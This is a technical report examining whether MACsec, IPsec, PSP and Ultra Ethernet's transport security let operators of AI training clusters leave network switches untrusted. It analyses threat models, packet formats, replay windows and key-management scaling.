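# Can encryption remove the need to trust network switches in AI training clusters?

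## What it means to leave a switch untrusted

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of accelerators, the specialised processors (mostly GPUs) that do the arithmetic. Each accelerator does only part of the work, so they exchange data continually, and much of that data passes through network switches, which read the address on each packet and forward it. Anyone who took over a switch could copy or alter the packets, which carry parts of an unreleased model.

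An operator can defend against hijacked switches in two broad ways. It can check which software each switch started with, a procedure called attestation, and stop using any switch that fails. Or it can encrypt traffic on the sending machines and decrypt it only on the receiving machines, so that someone who hijacks a switch cannot read the data passing through it. Relying on encryption alone would save the work of checking the thousands of switches in a large cluster, but whether it is enough depends on what the operator wants to protect and against whom.

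### The wiring of a training cluster

*Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (Hoefler, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three networks in a data centre of this kind. The local network connects accelerators within a server or rack, over distances up to about ten metres. The backend network connects servers across the building. The frontend network is the ordinary data-centre network for everything else, and some operators build it and the backend as one physical system.

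The local network in NVIDIA's machines is NVLink, a proprietary interconnect with its own switch chips. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) describes NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72 rack, which holds 72 GPUs and 18 NVLink switch chips. Each GPU has 18 ports, one for each switch chip, and can move up to 1.8 terabytes per second through them.

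Traffic that leaves the rack goes through network cards and Ethernet switches. *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6* (Araujo, Chow and colleagues, 2026) describes the networks on which OpenAI trains its frontier models. In its worked example, every GPU has a card that moves 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) per second, roughly an order of magnitude less than NVLink. Each card is split into eight ports, and each port connects to a different switch, which creates eight parallel networks, or planes. A first-tier switch connects to 256 card ports and 256 second-tier switches. Two tiers can connect 131,072 GPUs, and the longest path crosses three switches.

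This layout determines how much traffic one bad switch can reach. The sending card spreads each connection's packets evenly over the planes, typically along 128 to 256 paths. A first-tier switch in the eight-plane design therefore handles about an eighth of the traffic to and from its 256 cards. A second-tier switch handles a much smaller share of each card's traffic, but from many more machines. Neither share contains a whole model, but training repeats the same exchanges at every step for weeks or months, so the total data passing through each switch keeps growing.

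### What crosses the switches

A model is a very large set of numbers called weights. At each training step, the accelerators run examples through the model, producing intermediate results called activations, and then compute gradients, which give the direction in which each weight should change. Large runs combine four ways of dividing this work, and the division determines how much data crosses the network. In data parallelism, each group of accelerators has a full copy of the model and processes different examples, and the groups must add their gradients together. In pipeline parallelism, each group holds different layers and passes activations to the next group. Tensor parallelism splits individual layers across accelerators. Expert parallelism spreads out the sub-networks of a model that uses only some of them for each input.

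Tensor parallelism is the most demanding because it needs an exchange at every layer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts that exchange at about 0.2 milliseconds per layer across eight GPUs on NVLink, and puts tensor parallelism at 10 to 30 times slower on servers without NVLink's switches. Engineers therefore tend to keep it on the local network. The Ethernet switches carry the summed gradients and a good share of the activations.

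An attacker who controls a switch may also get the model's weights. A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights and the optimiser's state, to storage, and loads it again after a crash. These transfers are the best time to steal the model because all of it crosses the network at once. Gradients are a less obvious target, but someone with an early checkpoint and every summed gradient after it could in principle redo the optimiser's arithmetic and arrive at the final weights.

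Exchanges in which many accelerators combine or redistribute data are called collectives. The most common is the all-reduce, which leaves every participant holding the sum of everyone's numbers. In the ring version, n machines each cut their gradient into n pieces. For n − 1 rounds, every machine passes a piece to its neighbour, which adds its own values and passes the result on. For another n − 1 rounds, the finished sums travel round the ring. With 64 machines, a size that Araujo and colleagues tested, this makes 126 rounds. If someone alters a number during the first half, it goes into a sum that all 64 machines then use. Because the accelerators work in lockstep, each round ends only when its slowest transfer finishes.

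The transfers use remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets a network card read or write another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. The receiving card checks a key in the packet before allowing a write. In the protocol that Araujo and colleagues built, every data packet carries both the memory address and this key, so the receiving card can write packets to memory in whatever order they arrive. If the packets aren't encrypted, anyone who controls a switch on the path can read the address and key and forge writes to the same region of memory.

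### The attacker and the four properties

The attacker here fully controls one or more switches, and could have gained that control through a stolen administrator password, a poisoned software update or an exploited bug. The attacker can read and copy every packet that passes through, drop, delay, reorder, duplicate or change packets, and create new ones. The attacker does not control the servers, accelerators or network cards, and does not start with any encryption keys.

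It is reasonable to worry that a switch could be compromised. Araujo and colleagues call switch software complex and prone to bugs, and cite a three-month study of 180,000 data-centre switches in which software bugs caused 17% of the failures. They have also seen switches stop forwarding packets while every link still looked healthy. These failures were accidental, but software with such bugs probably also has faults that an attacker could exploit. The researchers' clusters run only three switch operating systems, so one such fault might expose many switches at once.

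An untrusted switch is one outside the trusted computing base (TCB). *Trusted computing base (TCB)*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency NIST, includes in the TCB all the hardware, firmware and software that together are "responsible for enforcing a security policy". Whether a component belongs to the TCB therefore depends on the policy. This report counts a component as inside the TCB for a property if its failure or malicious behavior could break that property. For example, a postal worker carrying a letter in a sealed, tamper-evident envelope is outside the TCB for the letter's secrecy, but can still read the address and throw the letter away.

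Four properties matter for a training network:

- Confidentiality of content: only the sending and receiving endpoints can learn what is in the packets.
- Integrity of content: the receiver accepts only what the sender sent, once, and in the place the sender meant it for. An old packet sent a second time breaks integrity although every bit of it is genuine.
- Secrecy of traffic patterns: an observer cannot work out who exchanges data with whom, how much and when, or what that implies about the job.
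- Availability: the data arrive, and soon enough for training to continue at a useful speed.

Vendors make a similar division. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) treats confidentiality, integrity and availability separately and puts denial of service out of scope, which is normal for a security product. "Secure" on a data sheet therefore usually means confidentiality and integrity, and a buyer who wants other properties, such as availability, has to look further.

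### What attesting a switch would prove

Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, describe the standard procedure for remotely verifying the software on switches and routers. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small tamper-resistant chip inside the device. As the switch starts, each stage of its software computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the next stage before launching it, writes the hash to a log, and combines it with a running value in the TPM. After startup, a separate computer, the verifier, requests the log and a copy of the running values, which the TPM signs with a key that never leaves the chip. The verifier checks the signature, recomputes the running values from the log, and compares each hash with a list of known good ones, usually from the manufacturer.

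A switch that passes attestation is the device it claims to be, and it started with software and settings that the operator approved. Fedorkow and colleagues describe the goal as assurance that the software and settings were authentic and unmodified when the device started.

Attestation at start-up does not detect bugs in approved software, because vulnerable code still matches its approved fingerprint. It also misses later changes. If an attacker sends a malformed packet that overruns a buffer in the switch's routing program and takes over the program in memory, the switch still returns a clean report. The procedure can be extended to record each program launched after start-up, but Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of what is running in memory to future work. Attestation also relies on the first code that runs without checking it, since no earlier code exists to measure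 it.

Attestation lowers the odds that a switch is hostile, and encryption limits what a hostile switch can do. An operator could sensibly want both. This report examines the view that encryption alone is enough.

### Authenticated encryption

NVIDIA's GPUs and the Ultra Ethernet standard both rely on AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, and so do most of the protocols an operator might choose. AES-GCM is authenticated encryption: besides hiding the data, it produces a tag by which the receiver can detect any change. The two endpoints share a secret key K, and the sender picks a 96-bit number N, the nonce, for each packet. The cipher cuts the data into 16-byte blocks P₁, P₂ and so on, and computes

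Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ AES_K(N, i + 1)

T = GHASH_H(A, C) ⊕ AES_K(N, 1)

Here ⊕ flips the bits of one operand wherever the other has a 1, C is the encrypted data, and T is the tag. A is any unencrypted part of the packet that the tag also covers, such as an address. GHASH treats A and C as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at a secret point H, which the cipher derives from K. The receiver recomputes the tag and discards the packet if the result differs from the tag that arrived.

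With the first formula alone, flipping a bit of C flips the same bit of P and nothing else. An attacker who knows the layout of a packet could therefore reverse the sign of every gradient in it without learning a single value. With the tag, the attacker would also have to guess a matching 128-bit number. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that altering encrypted traffic is very unlikely to have a predictable result, and that the danger lies in silent errors, but this is too generous to the first formula without the tag.

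The nonce must never repeat under one key. If it does, the AES terms cancel and C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′, so the attacker learns the difference between two secret messages. The attacker can also use the repeat to form an equation that narrows down H, and anyone who has H can forge tags. Well-made systems therefore stop rather than reuse a nonce. NVIDIA (2025) warns in its release notes that transfers between the processor and an H100 GPU fail once the supply of nonces runs out, and advises customers to replace keys often or restart the protected machine.

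Nonces also help against replays. If sender and receiver both count messages and build the nonce from the count, a repeated message no longer matches the receiver's count and fails the check. This works well on a single link that delivers messages in order. When a network sends packets along hundreds of paths, they arrive out of order, so the receiver has to remember which recent numbers it has already accepted.

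AES-GCM does not change the length of the data it encrypts. The header fields that a switch needs for forwarding stay readable, and the tag cannot cover fields that switches legitimately rewrite on the way, such as congestion marks.

### Two positions and one argument

The industry has not settled on one answer. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *Ultra Ethernet Specification v1.0.1* (2025), an open standard for AI networks, classes switches as untrusted and only part of the hardware in each endpoint's network interface as trusted. Later revisions have kept this classification; the changes to the security section listed in the consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) concern a detail of how endpoints construct nonces.

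NVIDIA instead trusts the switches inside the server. Its Protected PCIe mode places eight GPUs and the four NVLink switches between them in one protected virtual machine, leaves traffic among the GPUs unencrypted for speed, and, according to NVIDIA's announcement, extends attestation to the switches. The newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt NVLink traffic, but Nertney and Gilson (2026), both NVIDIA engineers, still describe a plan to attest GPUs, processors and NVLink switches as one trusted system in the next generation of racks.

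These positions concern different switches, and they do not strictly contradict each other. An NVLink switch sits in the same chassis or rack as the GPUs it serves, while an Ethernet switch may be a hundred metres away and serve hundreds of machines. But they show the choice clearly enough, and the case for leaving Ethernet switches unchecked can be written as an argument with seven premises:

1. No plaintext and no key ever reaches a switch.
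2. The receiver detects every packet that a switch has changed, invented or replayed.
3. The endpoints that hold the keys can be trusted.
4. The cost of the encryption is bearable.
5. What the metadata reveal (addresses, sizes, times, counts and readable header fields) does not matter.
6. What a switch can do to delivery, by dropping or delaying packets for instance, does not matter.
7. No switch does a job that itself needs trust.

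Therefore, attesting the switches is unnecessary.

Whether premises 1 and 2 hold depends on the protocol. Some widely used protocols decrypt and re-encrypt traffic at every switch, which makes premise 1 false for them. Premise 3 shifts trust from the switches to the network cards and the service that distributes the keys. Premise 4 has to hold at 800 gigabits per second for each GPU. Premise 7 fails when a switch adds up gradients to speed up an all-reduce, because it must decrypt numbers encrypted with AES-GCM before it can add them.

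Premises 5 and 6, by contrast, are judgements about what the operator cares about. A company that fears only the theft of its weights may readily accept both. One that fears sabotage of a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars will not accept premise 6, no matter how good the cipher is.

If a premise is false, the switch is back inside the TCB for some property, but attestation may not fix the problem. If premise 5 is false, for example, attestation doesn't help, because even a switch running flawless, attested software sends packets whose sizes and timing anyone with a tap on the fibre can record. Anyone who argues for attestation because a premise is false therefore also has to show that checking the switch's software would help.

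## MACsec, IPsec and PSP: where each one decrypts

Premise 1 holds only if no device between the two network cards has the plaintext or a key. Operators can encrypt a training network with one of three established protocols, MACsec, IPsec or PSP. All three normally use AES-GCM, so they differ less in how well they encrypt than in which devices decrypt. This section compares them by following one packet from card A, through two switches, to card B.

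### One packet without encryption

Suppose card A writes 4,096 bytes of gradients into machine B's memory. Many Ethernet clusters do this with RoCEv2, which puts RDMA operations inside ordinary internet packets. Inavolu and Hasan (2026), in *MACsec-Protected RDMA on DPUs*, list the parts of such a packet in the order in which they travel:

- an Ethernet header, with the hardware addresses (MAC addresses) of the devices at the two ends of the current cable
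- an IP header, with the network addresses of cards A and B
- a UDP header, with two port numbers, of which the destination port, 4791, marks the packet as RoCEv2
- a transport header, with the type of operation, the connection's number and a packet sequence number
- an RDMA header, with the memory address to write to, the key that permits the write, and the length
- the gradients
- two checksums

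Without encryption, anyone who controls either switch can read all of this. The checksums detect only accidental damage, because an attacker who changes the gradients can compute new checksums without knowing a secret.

Common encryption software doesn't help either. TLS, which secures websites, and an operating system's IPsec code both work on packets that pass through the machine's processor, and Inavolu and Hasan point out that RDMA bypasses the processor. The network card therefore has to encrypt the packets as they pass through its hardware. This is called inline encryption.

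The table shows what an attacker could read at each point on the route. Packet sizes and times are visible everywhere.

| Attacker's position | No encryption | MACsec on every cable | IPsec or PSP from card to card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cable from card A to switch 1 | Everything | MAC addresses, MACsec tag | MAC and IP addresses, encryption header |
| Inside switch 1 | Everything | Everything | MAC and IP addresses, encryption header |
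| Cable between the switches | Everything | MAC addresses, MACsec tag | MAC and IP addresses, encryption header |
| Inside switch 2 | Everything | Everything | MAC and IP addresses, encryption header |
| Cable from switch 2 to card B | Everything | MAC addresses, MACsec tag | MAC and IP addresses, encryption header |

### MACsec on every cable

MACsec (IEEE standard 802.1AE) encrypts Ethernet frames between two neighbouring devices. The devices start with a shared long-term secret. They use the MACsec Key Agreement (MKA) protocol to prove to each other that they know the secret, and one of them generates a session key and sends it encrypted to the other.

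A MACsec frame starts with the two MAC addresses, which are authenticated but not encrypted. A security tag follows, then the encrypted remainder of the frame, including the IP header, and finally the 16-byte authentication tag. According to Nokia's *MACsec 802.1AE header*, the security tag contains a packet number, a short number identifying the session key, and optionally an identifier for the sender's channel. In the original version of the standard, the channel identifier and the packet number together form the nonce. The receiver also uses the packet number to reject replayed frames.

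MACsec's packet number originally had 32 bits. A link running at 800 gigabits per second with 4,096-byte packets would use up all 2³² values in about three minutes. In 2013 the IEEE added cipher suites with longer packet numbers so that one key can protect far more frames (IEEE 802.1, *802.1AE*).

Card A encrypts its packet with the key it shares with switch 1. Switch 1 needs the IP header to route the packet, so it decrypts the frame on arrival. It looks up the destination, writes new MAC addresses, and encrypts the frame again with the key it shares with switch 2. Switch 2 does the same using the keys it shares with switch 1 and card B, and card B decrypts the frame. In this hop-by-hop encryption, each switch has the whole packet in plaintext between its input and output ports.

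Reading the traffic might not require an exploit. *MACsec Enhanced* (Bidgoli, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) warns that a router could mirror a protected flow to an unprotected port while the flow is unencrypted. The paper is a proposal to the IEEE from engineers at Nokia, Broadcom, Red Hat and three telecom operators. Mirroring is a standard diagnostic feature, so a stolen administrator password could be enough. Premise 2 also fails, because a hostile switch can reverse the sign of the gradients and then compute a valid tag for the altered frame with its own key. Attestation would help somewhat in such a network, but it would miss a mirroring rule added after start-up.

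MACsec works this way by design. *MACsec hops*, Seaman's note on the reasons for the design, quotes the standard's statement that MACsec protects communication between trusted components and "cannot protect against attacks facilitated by the trusted components themselves". Seaman explains that the designers wanted each switch to check each frame because an ordinary Ethernet switch learns where a device is from the source address on the device's frames. An attacker on another cable can forge a frame with the same address, and the switch will start sending the victim's traffic the wrong way. IPsec between the endpoints can't prevent this, because the switch has no key with which to check IPsec's tags. In a worse version that Seaman describes, the attacker disrupts a user only while the user is sending IPsec traffic, until the user gets frustrated and turns the encryption off.

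MACsec is therefore useful against someone who can reach a cable but not a switch. Semiconductor Engineering's *Network Security For AI/HPC* reports that MACsec is still used for links between data centres, and that it is increasingly built into the optical transceivers for those links. This use makes sense because a fibre between two buildings may run for kilometres through unguarded ducts, while the switches at its ends sit in locked rooms. MACsec also hides the IP addresses from someone tapping the cable, which card-to-card encryption does not. An operator can use both, but needs to check that MACsec's encryption is turned on, because a link can run with authentication alone.

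### MACsec across several switches

Seaman explains that a carrier's network of Ethernet switches (which the standard calls bridges) can count as a single hop between two customer devices, so MACsec neighbours do not have to share a physical cable. The neighbours find each other by sending their key-agreement messages to a special group address. Some types of bridge forward messages sent to a given group address and others always stop them, so the choice of address determines which device answers. The bridges in between forward the encrypted frames using only their MAC addresses. In 2017 the IEEE standardised devices for using MACsec this way.

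In principle, cards A and B could be MACsec neighbours in the same way. If switches 1 and 2 forwarded purely on MAC addresses, neither would need a key, and premise 1 would hold. Inavolu and Hasan make this kind of assumption in their design, which uses MACsec to encrypt RoCEv2 between two network cards that have their own processors (DPUs). They name a rogue switch among the threats to unencrypted traffic, but their design removes that threat only if the switches forward the frames without decrypting them. Large training networks generally route on IP headers, including the OpenAI network that Araujo and colleagues describe. In such a network, card A's MACsec neighbour would be the first switch.

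Bidgoli and colleagues propose changing the standard to avoid this. Their version leaves the IP header readable and unauthenticated, puts the security tag after it, and encrypts only what follows, so routers along the way can forward the packet without a key. They say most of the changes already work in existing networks.

The effect on trust depends on where the encryption starts. The proposal describes encryption from an originating router to a terminating router. On a three-switch path, encrypting from the first switch to the last would protect the packet only from the middle one. The first and last switches, which are next to the servers, would still handle plaintext. If the network cards did the encrypting, all three switches would be outside the trusted computing base for content, but MACsec would then be an end-to-end protocol much like IPsec that people have less experience with.

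The proposal also has a nonce problem that matters particularly for AI clusters. A MACsec engine normally serves one port and keeps its own packet count. If a device spreads one flow over several ports, every engine has to use the same key, and two engines that both count from 1 will repeat nonces. The eight-port cards in Araujo and colleagues' design would face this problem because they spread every connection over all their ports. Bidgoli and colleagues suggest changing the packet number field so that engines can coordinate, but concede that it might be hard to get this change.

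### IPsec from card to card

IPsec is a family of internet standards for encrypting IP traffic. Its Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) protocol protects the data. Two endpoints run a key exchange and set up a security association, which is a record of the key, the cipher, the packet count and a number called the Security Parameters Index (SPI). The sender puts the SPI in each packet so the receiver can find the right record.

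*The Use of Galois/Counter Mode (GCM) in IPsec Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP)* (Viega and McGrew, 2005) explains why an association covers only one direction. The nonce consists of a four-byte value that stays constant for the life of the association and an eight-byte value, usually a counter, that the packet carries. If A and B encrypted under one key and both counted from 1, they would probably use the same nonces, so each direction needs its own key. The paper also rules out manually configured keys, because a machine that restarted with the same key and a counter set back to zero would repeat the nonces it had already used.

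ESP has two main modes. In transport mode, the sender inserts the ESP header between the IP header and the UDP header and encrypts everything after it, including the port numbers, the RDMA header with its memory key, and the gradients. In tunnel mode, the sender encrypts the entire original packet, including its IP header, and puts a new IP header in front. Transport mode is the natural choice between two cards. Tunnel mode is more useful when the original addresses belong to virtual machines, or when a gateway encrypts for many computers.

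When either mode runs from card A to card B, both switches see an IP header, an SPI, a sequence number and ciphertext. They have no key, so premise 1 holds. They can change the IP header without detection, which is necessary because routers decrement its hop limit, but changing anything after that header makes the tag check fail. If a switch rewrites the destination address, the packet goes to a card that lacks the key and discards it.

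Using IPsec does not by itself guarantee any of this. A tunnel may end at a gateway in front of a group of servers, as it often does when companies connect one site to another. If that gateway is a switch, the switch has the key and the plaintext. Premise 1 holds only if the associations end at the network cards, so an operator relying on it should check where they end.

For RDMA, the network card has to do almost all the IPsec work in hardware, including security association lookup, encryption and packet numbering. Some cards do this. Semiconductor Engineering expects IPsec to keep protecting RoCE, among other traffic, and expects cards that support both RoCE and Ultra Ethernet to need IPsec hardware for RoCE.

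#### The replay window

ESP authenticates each packet's sequence number, which the receiver uses to reject repeated or old packets. *Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Klassert, Antony and Hopps, 2026), a draft successor to ESP, describes the method, which is the same in both protocols. The receiver remembers the highest number it has verified and keeps a list of the recent numbers it has accepted, called the window. It discards a packet whose number is on the list or too old for the window. It updates the window only after verifying the packet's authentication tag, because otherwise an attacker could push the window forward with a forged number and make genuine packets look old.

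The draft requires a window of at least 64 packets, recommends larger ones for fast networks, and gives no figure for the fastest. At 800 gigabits per second, 64 packets of 4,096 bytes pass in 2.6 microseconds. If the sender spreads packets over many paths, any genuine packet that arrives more than 2.6 microseconds behind the newest one will be thrown away as stale. To avoid this, the window w has to satisfy

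w ≥ R × Δ / L

where R is the data rate, Δ the largest difference in delay between paths, and L the packet length. With a difference of 50 microseconds, w comes to about 1,200 packets. One bit per packet is enough, so a single window is cheap, but the receiver needs one for every association.

A card with a large enough window rejects everything that a switch has altered, forged or replayed, so premise 2 holds as well. But replay protection is optional. An ESP receiver can turn it off without the sender's agreement, and in ESP's draft successor the two sides can agree to omit it in data centres where a higher-layer protocol catches repeats.

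### Why a key for every pair grows badly

Each of n endpoints may send to n − 1 others, and each direction needs its own association. The network as a whole therefore has n(n − 1) associations, and each card keeps 2(n − 1) of them, half for sending and half for receiving. Using the 256 bytes per entry that Google's engineers assumed in a similar calculation:

| Endpoints | Associations in the network | Associations per card | Memory per card |
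|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4,032 | 126 | 32 kB |
| 1,024 | 1,047,552 | 2,046 | 0.5 MB |
| 16,384 | 268,419,072 | 32,766 | 8.4 MB |
| 131,072 | 17,179,738,112 | 262,142 | 67 MB |

The last row is the size that two tiers of switches can reach in Araujo and colleagues' design. The network total grows with the square of n and determines the load on a key service, since setting up every pair at that size would take 8.6 billion key exchanges. The card's share grows only in proportion to n, but 67 megabytes is probably still more than a network chip can keep in its fastest memory. At full speed, about 24 million packets arrive every second, and each needs the right key immediately.

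Real jobs need fewer keys than this. In a ring all-reduce, a card exchanges data with two neighbours, so it needs four associations at any cluster size. Expert parallelism needs more because many cards exchange data with many others. An operator who wants a separate key for each connection, perhaps to separate customers on a shared machine, needs a multiple of the numbers in the table.

With MACsec, a network card needs keys only for the switch at the other end of its cable, whether the cluster has 64 machines or 100,000, because the switches decrypt the traffic. Ultra Ethernet limits the number of keys differently, by letting a group of endpoints, called a secure domain, share one secret.

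### PSP: the receiver recomputes the key

Google ran into the memory problem before AI clusters made it common. Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh (2022), in *Announcing PSP's cryptographic hardware offload at scale is now open source*, report that encrypting traffic in software took about 0.7% of Google's processing power, so the company wanted to move the work to network cards. Many customers shared the machines, so each connection needed its own key, and the cards had to support millions of live connections and 100,000 new ones per second. TLS was too closely tied to TCP and to state in the operating system. IPsec hardware kept its keys in a table, which would take about 5 gigabytes for 10 million connections at 256 bytes per direction.

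PSP (the letters stand for PSP Security Protocol) gets rid of the receiver's table. Here is how card A obtains a key for sending to card B:

1. Card B generates a random device key, which never leaves the card.
2. When A wants to connect, software on B asks card B for a connection key. The card picks an SPI and computes the connection key from the device key and the SPI.
3. B sends the SPI and the connection key to A over a channel that is already secure, such as a TLS session.
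4. A stores the connection key. For each packet, A's software hands the key to card A along with the data, and card A encrypts the packet and writes the SPI in its header.
5. Card B reads the SPI, computes the connection key again, checks and decrypts the packet, and keeps nothing.

For traffic in the other direction, the roles swap. A switch can read the SPI, but without the device key the SPI is useless.

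PSP removes only the receiver's half of the state, because the sender still stores one key for every connection. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *PSP Security Protocol*, the sender's half is easier to handle. A sender can wait for a key to arrive from slow memory, but a receiver that waits may have to drop the packets that pile up. The card usually replaces its device key daily and keeps the previous one for a while, and a bit in the packet header shows which of the two to use.

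A PSP packet has the original IP header, a new UDP header, the PSP header, the original transport header and data, and the authentication tag. The Crypt Offset field sets how many bytes after the PSP header stay readable, though the tag still covers them. Google uses this to sample packets in the network and attribute traffic to applications. For the RoCEv2 packet described above, an offset of 20 bytes would expose the port numbers, the connection number and the sequence number, but hide the memory address and its access key. An offset of 36 bytes would expose the address and key too. Even then, a hostile switch could not forge a write or alter one undetected, because it could not produce a valid tag.

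Vahdat and Hassas Yeganeh write that the UDP checksum protects the new UDP header. It protects only against accidental changes, since a hostile switch can alter the header and recompute the checksum. Such tampering doesn't endanger the content, because the header only helps to steer the packet.

#### Replays and the start of a connection

Premise 2 needs more care with PSP than with IPsec. A PSP receiver that keeps no state for each connection can't detect repeated packets itself, so it relies on the transport protocol to reject them. RoCEv2 numbers its packets with only 24 bits. A single connection at 800 gigabits per second with 4,096-byte packets uses all 16.8 million numbers in about 0.7 seconds and then repeats them, while the PSP key may last a day or more. A hostile switch could save a packet, wait until its number came up again, and deliver the saved copy in place of the new packet.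 The copy would have a valid tag and the expected number, so the receiver could write old gradients into its memory. Premise 2 would therefore not fully hold for RoCEv2 running unchanged over PSP. A transport protocol whose packet counter never repeats under one key would prevent this attack.

The Linux documentation describes a different weakness, which affects TCP connections that start unencrypted and then switch to PSP. Suppose a switch adds 100 to the sequence numbers of all the opening packets. When encryption starts, the switch can no longer change the numbers, and the receiver expects the stream to continue 100 bytes later than it does. The receiver discards the first 100 encrypted bytes as data it already has, so the switch has deleted part of an authenticated stream without breaking the cipher. The documentation recommends that applications exchange a special message as soon as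 PSP starts, so that they can detect if it goes missing.

#### Where PSP runs today

In 2022 Google used PSP for traffic within and between its data centres, and offloading the encryption was saving 0.5% of its processing power. Google's experience with remote procedure calls and cloud customers' traffic is good evidence that PSP can handle very many connections, but weaker evidence that it can handle gradient exchanges, which have fewer connections at far higher speeds. Broadcom (2026) lists PSP alongside MACsec and Ultra Ethernet's group keys among the security options for AI networks.

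Linux has supported PSP since version 6.18. *What's next for the PSP Security Protocol*, NetDevConf's announcement of a 2026 workshop, lists Broadcom, Intel and Nvidia among the makers of devices that support it. The Linux version works only for TCP, requires a capable network card, and leaves the key exchange to the application. It could protect a checkpoint sent to storage over TCP, but not gradients sent by RDMA. To protect those, the card would have to apply PSP beneath its own RDMA transport.

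### Stateless keys in IPsec's successor

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains IPsec, is working on a replacement for ESP that adopts several of PSP's ideas. The latest version of the draft, by Klassert and colleagues, dates from August 2026. It adds a Crypt Offset and a 16-bit Session ID that switches can read. It also lets two endpoints divide one association into many smaller ones, each with its own counter and a key that both sides derive from a single root key and the Session ID. A card with little memory can store only the root key and compute the others as packets arrive. The draft lists one implementation, for Linux, which is at the alpha stage.

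Xia, Jiang and Yue (2026), in *Stateless Encryption Profile for Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)*, go further. They are engineers at Huawei and China Mobile, and AI computing is one of their four use cases. They propose giving each participant one or more root keys, from which sender and receiver compute the key for any packet:

DataKey = KDF(MasterSecret, ProfileLabel, CanonicalContext, OutputLength)

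A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way function that turns one secret into many independent keys. The master secret comes from the root keys. The context contains at least identifiers for the group of endpoints and for the device or connection, an epoch number that changes over time, and, where needed, the direction of traffic.

Unlike PSP, this also removes the sender's stored keys. But with shared root keys, every member can compute the keys for the whole group, so an attacker who breaks into one member can read everyone's traffic. In PSP, only card B's hardware can compute the keys for traffic to B, and A learns only the ones it needs. Xia and colleagues tell operators to assess how far such a compromise would spread. Members also have to put something unique to the sender into the context or the nonce, or two of them could repeat a nonce under the same key. The proposal does not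 resolve replay protection for fully stateless receivers, for the same reason that PSP does not.

The AI use case contains a bigger problem for premise 1. Xia and colleagues draw a cluster as several trusted domains joined by boxes labelled "DPU/Switch". A box on the border may derive one key for its own domain and another for the next, and convert traffic between them. If that box is a switch, it decrypts and re-encrypts just as a MACsec switch does, so it is back inside the trusted computing base for that traffic. Xia and colleagues ask for strict limits on how much plaintext and key material such a proxy handles. The draft is at an early stage and does not yet fix the exact packet format or the derivation function. A cluster owner could also adopt the stateless keys without the proxies.

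### Choosing a path for an encrypted packet

Hiding the headers makes it harder for switches to spread traffic across routes. A switch with several equally good routes to a destination usually picks one by hashing the packet's IP addresses, protocol number and ports. RoCEv2 senders vary the UDP source port between connections so that different connections take different routes. IPsec in transport mode encrypts the UDP header, including the ports, so every packet from card A to card B produces the same hash and takes the same route, however many connections they have open.

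The cost can be large. Suppose eight pairs of cards each send one stream at full speed through a switch with eight equal links, and the hash assigns each stream to a link at random. The chance that all eight streams land on different links is 8!/8⁸, about 0.24%. Almost always, two or more streams share a link, and the slowest one holds up the whole job. The remedy is a field outside the encryption that the sender can vary:

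- MACsec on every cable needs none, because each switch reads the original headers after decrypting.
- ESP can travel inside an extra UDP header. Engineers introduced this to get IPsec through home routers that rewrite addresses, and the draft successor lets the sender use a different source port for each of its smaller associations, partly so that switches can spread them. Switches that understand the new header could also hash the Session ID.
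- PSP always has an outer UDP header. Linux computes its source port from the inner connection's addresses and ports, so each connection stays on one route while different connections spread out.

Spreading a single connection over many paths makes the replay window a problem again, because packets on different paths arrive out of order. The smaller associations help because, if each path has its own counter, packets on that path arrive nearly in order and a short window is enough. But the receiver then has to keep one window per path, so 256 paths require 256 windows for every association.

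Araujo and colleagues' network avoids hashing by using segment routing, in which the sender writes the route into the IPv6 header and the switches follow it. IPsec transport mode and PSP leave that header unencrypted, so a card could encrypt everything after it and still choose the path of every packet.

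## Ultra Ethernet transport security

With PSP, a receiving card no longer stores a key for every connection, but the sending card still does. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium designed its transport security sublayer (TSS) to remove the sender's stored keys as well. TSS gives one secret to a group of network cards, and each card computes the keys it needs from that secret.

TSS is a sublayer of the transport protocol that the consortium designed to replace RoCEv2. In the same protocol, the semantic sublayer describes an operation, such as a write to a memory address, and the packet delivery sublayer numbers the packets, acknowledges them and resends lost ones. TSS encrypts the output of both before transmission and decrypts it on arrival.

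Operators can leave TSS off. The consortium's specification, which Hoefler and colleagues treat as the final authority, defines it as optional, although heise's *Ultra Ethernet is ready* describes AES-GCM encryption as standard on every connection. Cards with TSS also have to handle protected and unprotected traffic side by side. A cluster with Ultra Ethernet cards therefore encrypts traffic only where somebody has turned encryption on.

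The consortium borrowed heavily from PSP, IPsec and MACsec, and credits two academic papers as inspiration. *sRDMA* (2020), by Taranov, Rothenberger, Perrig and Hoefler, moved the authentication and encryption of RDMA traffic into the network card. *ReDMArk* (2021), by the same four researchers, described ways to bypass RDMA's own security mechanisms, such as the memory access key. The consortium wanted its design to prevent all documented attacks efficiently.

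The Ultra Ethernet Consortium lists version 1.0.3, from July 2026, as the current specification. The security section has changed little since version 1.0.1. The consortium's *Release Notes* (2026) for version 1.0.2 correct the byte order of derived keys and clarify which output bits form a value called the nonce mask. Version 1.0.3 clarifies how cards create that mask when they use the shared key directly.

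### The trust model

The Ultra Ethernet Consortium describes its approach as "zero trust", meaning that the endpoints do not trust the network between them. It assumes an attacker who can do whatever a hijacked switch could do, at any point on the path. The only trusted part of each network card is the one that holds the keys and does the cryptography, so premise 1 holds wherever TSS is on.

The consortium's guarantees rest on some large assumptions and exclusions:

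- It does not define how an operator attests or authenticates a card, or how anyone generates, distributes and refreshes the keys.
- It assumes that the attacker has not taken over the trusted part of a card, or the privileged software that assigns job numbers and security settings.
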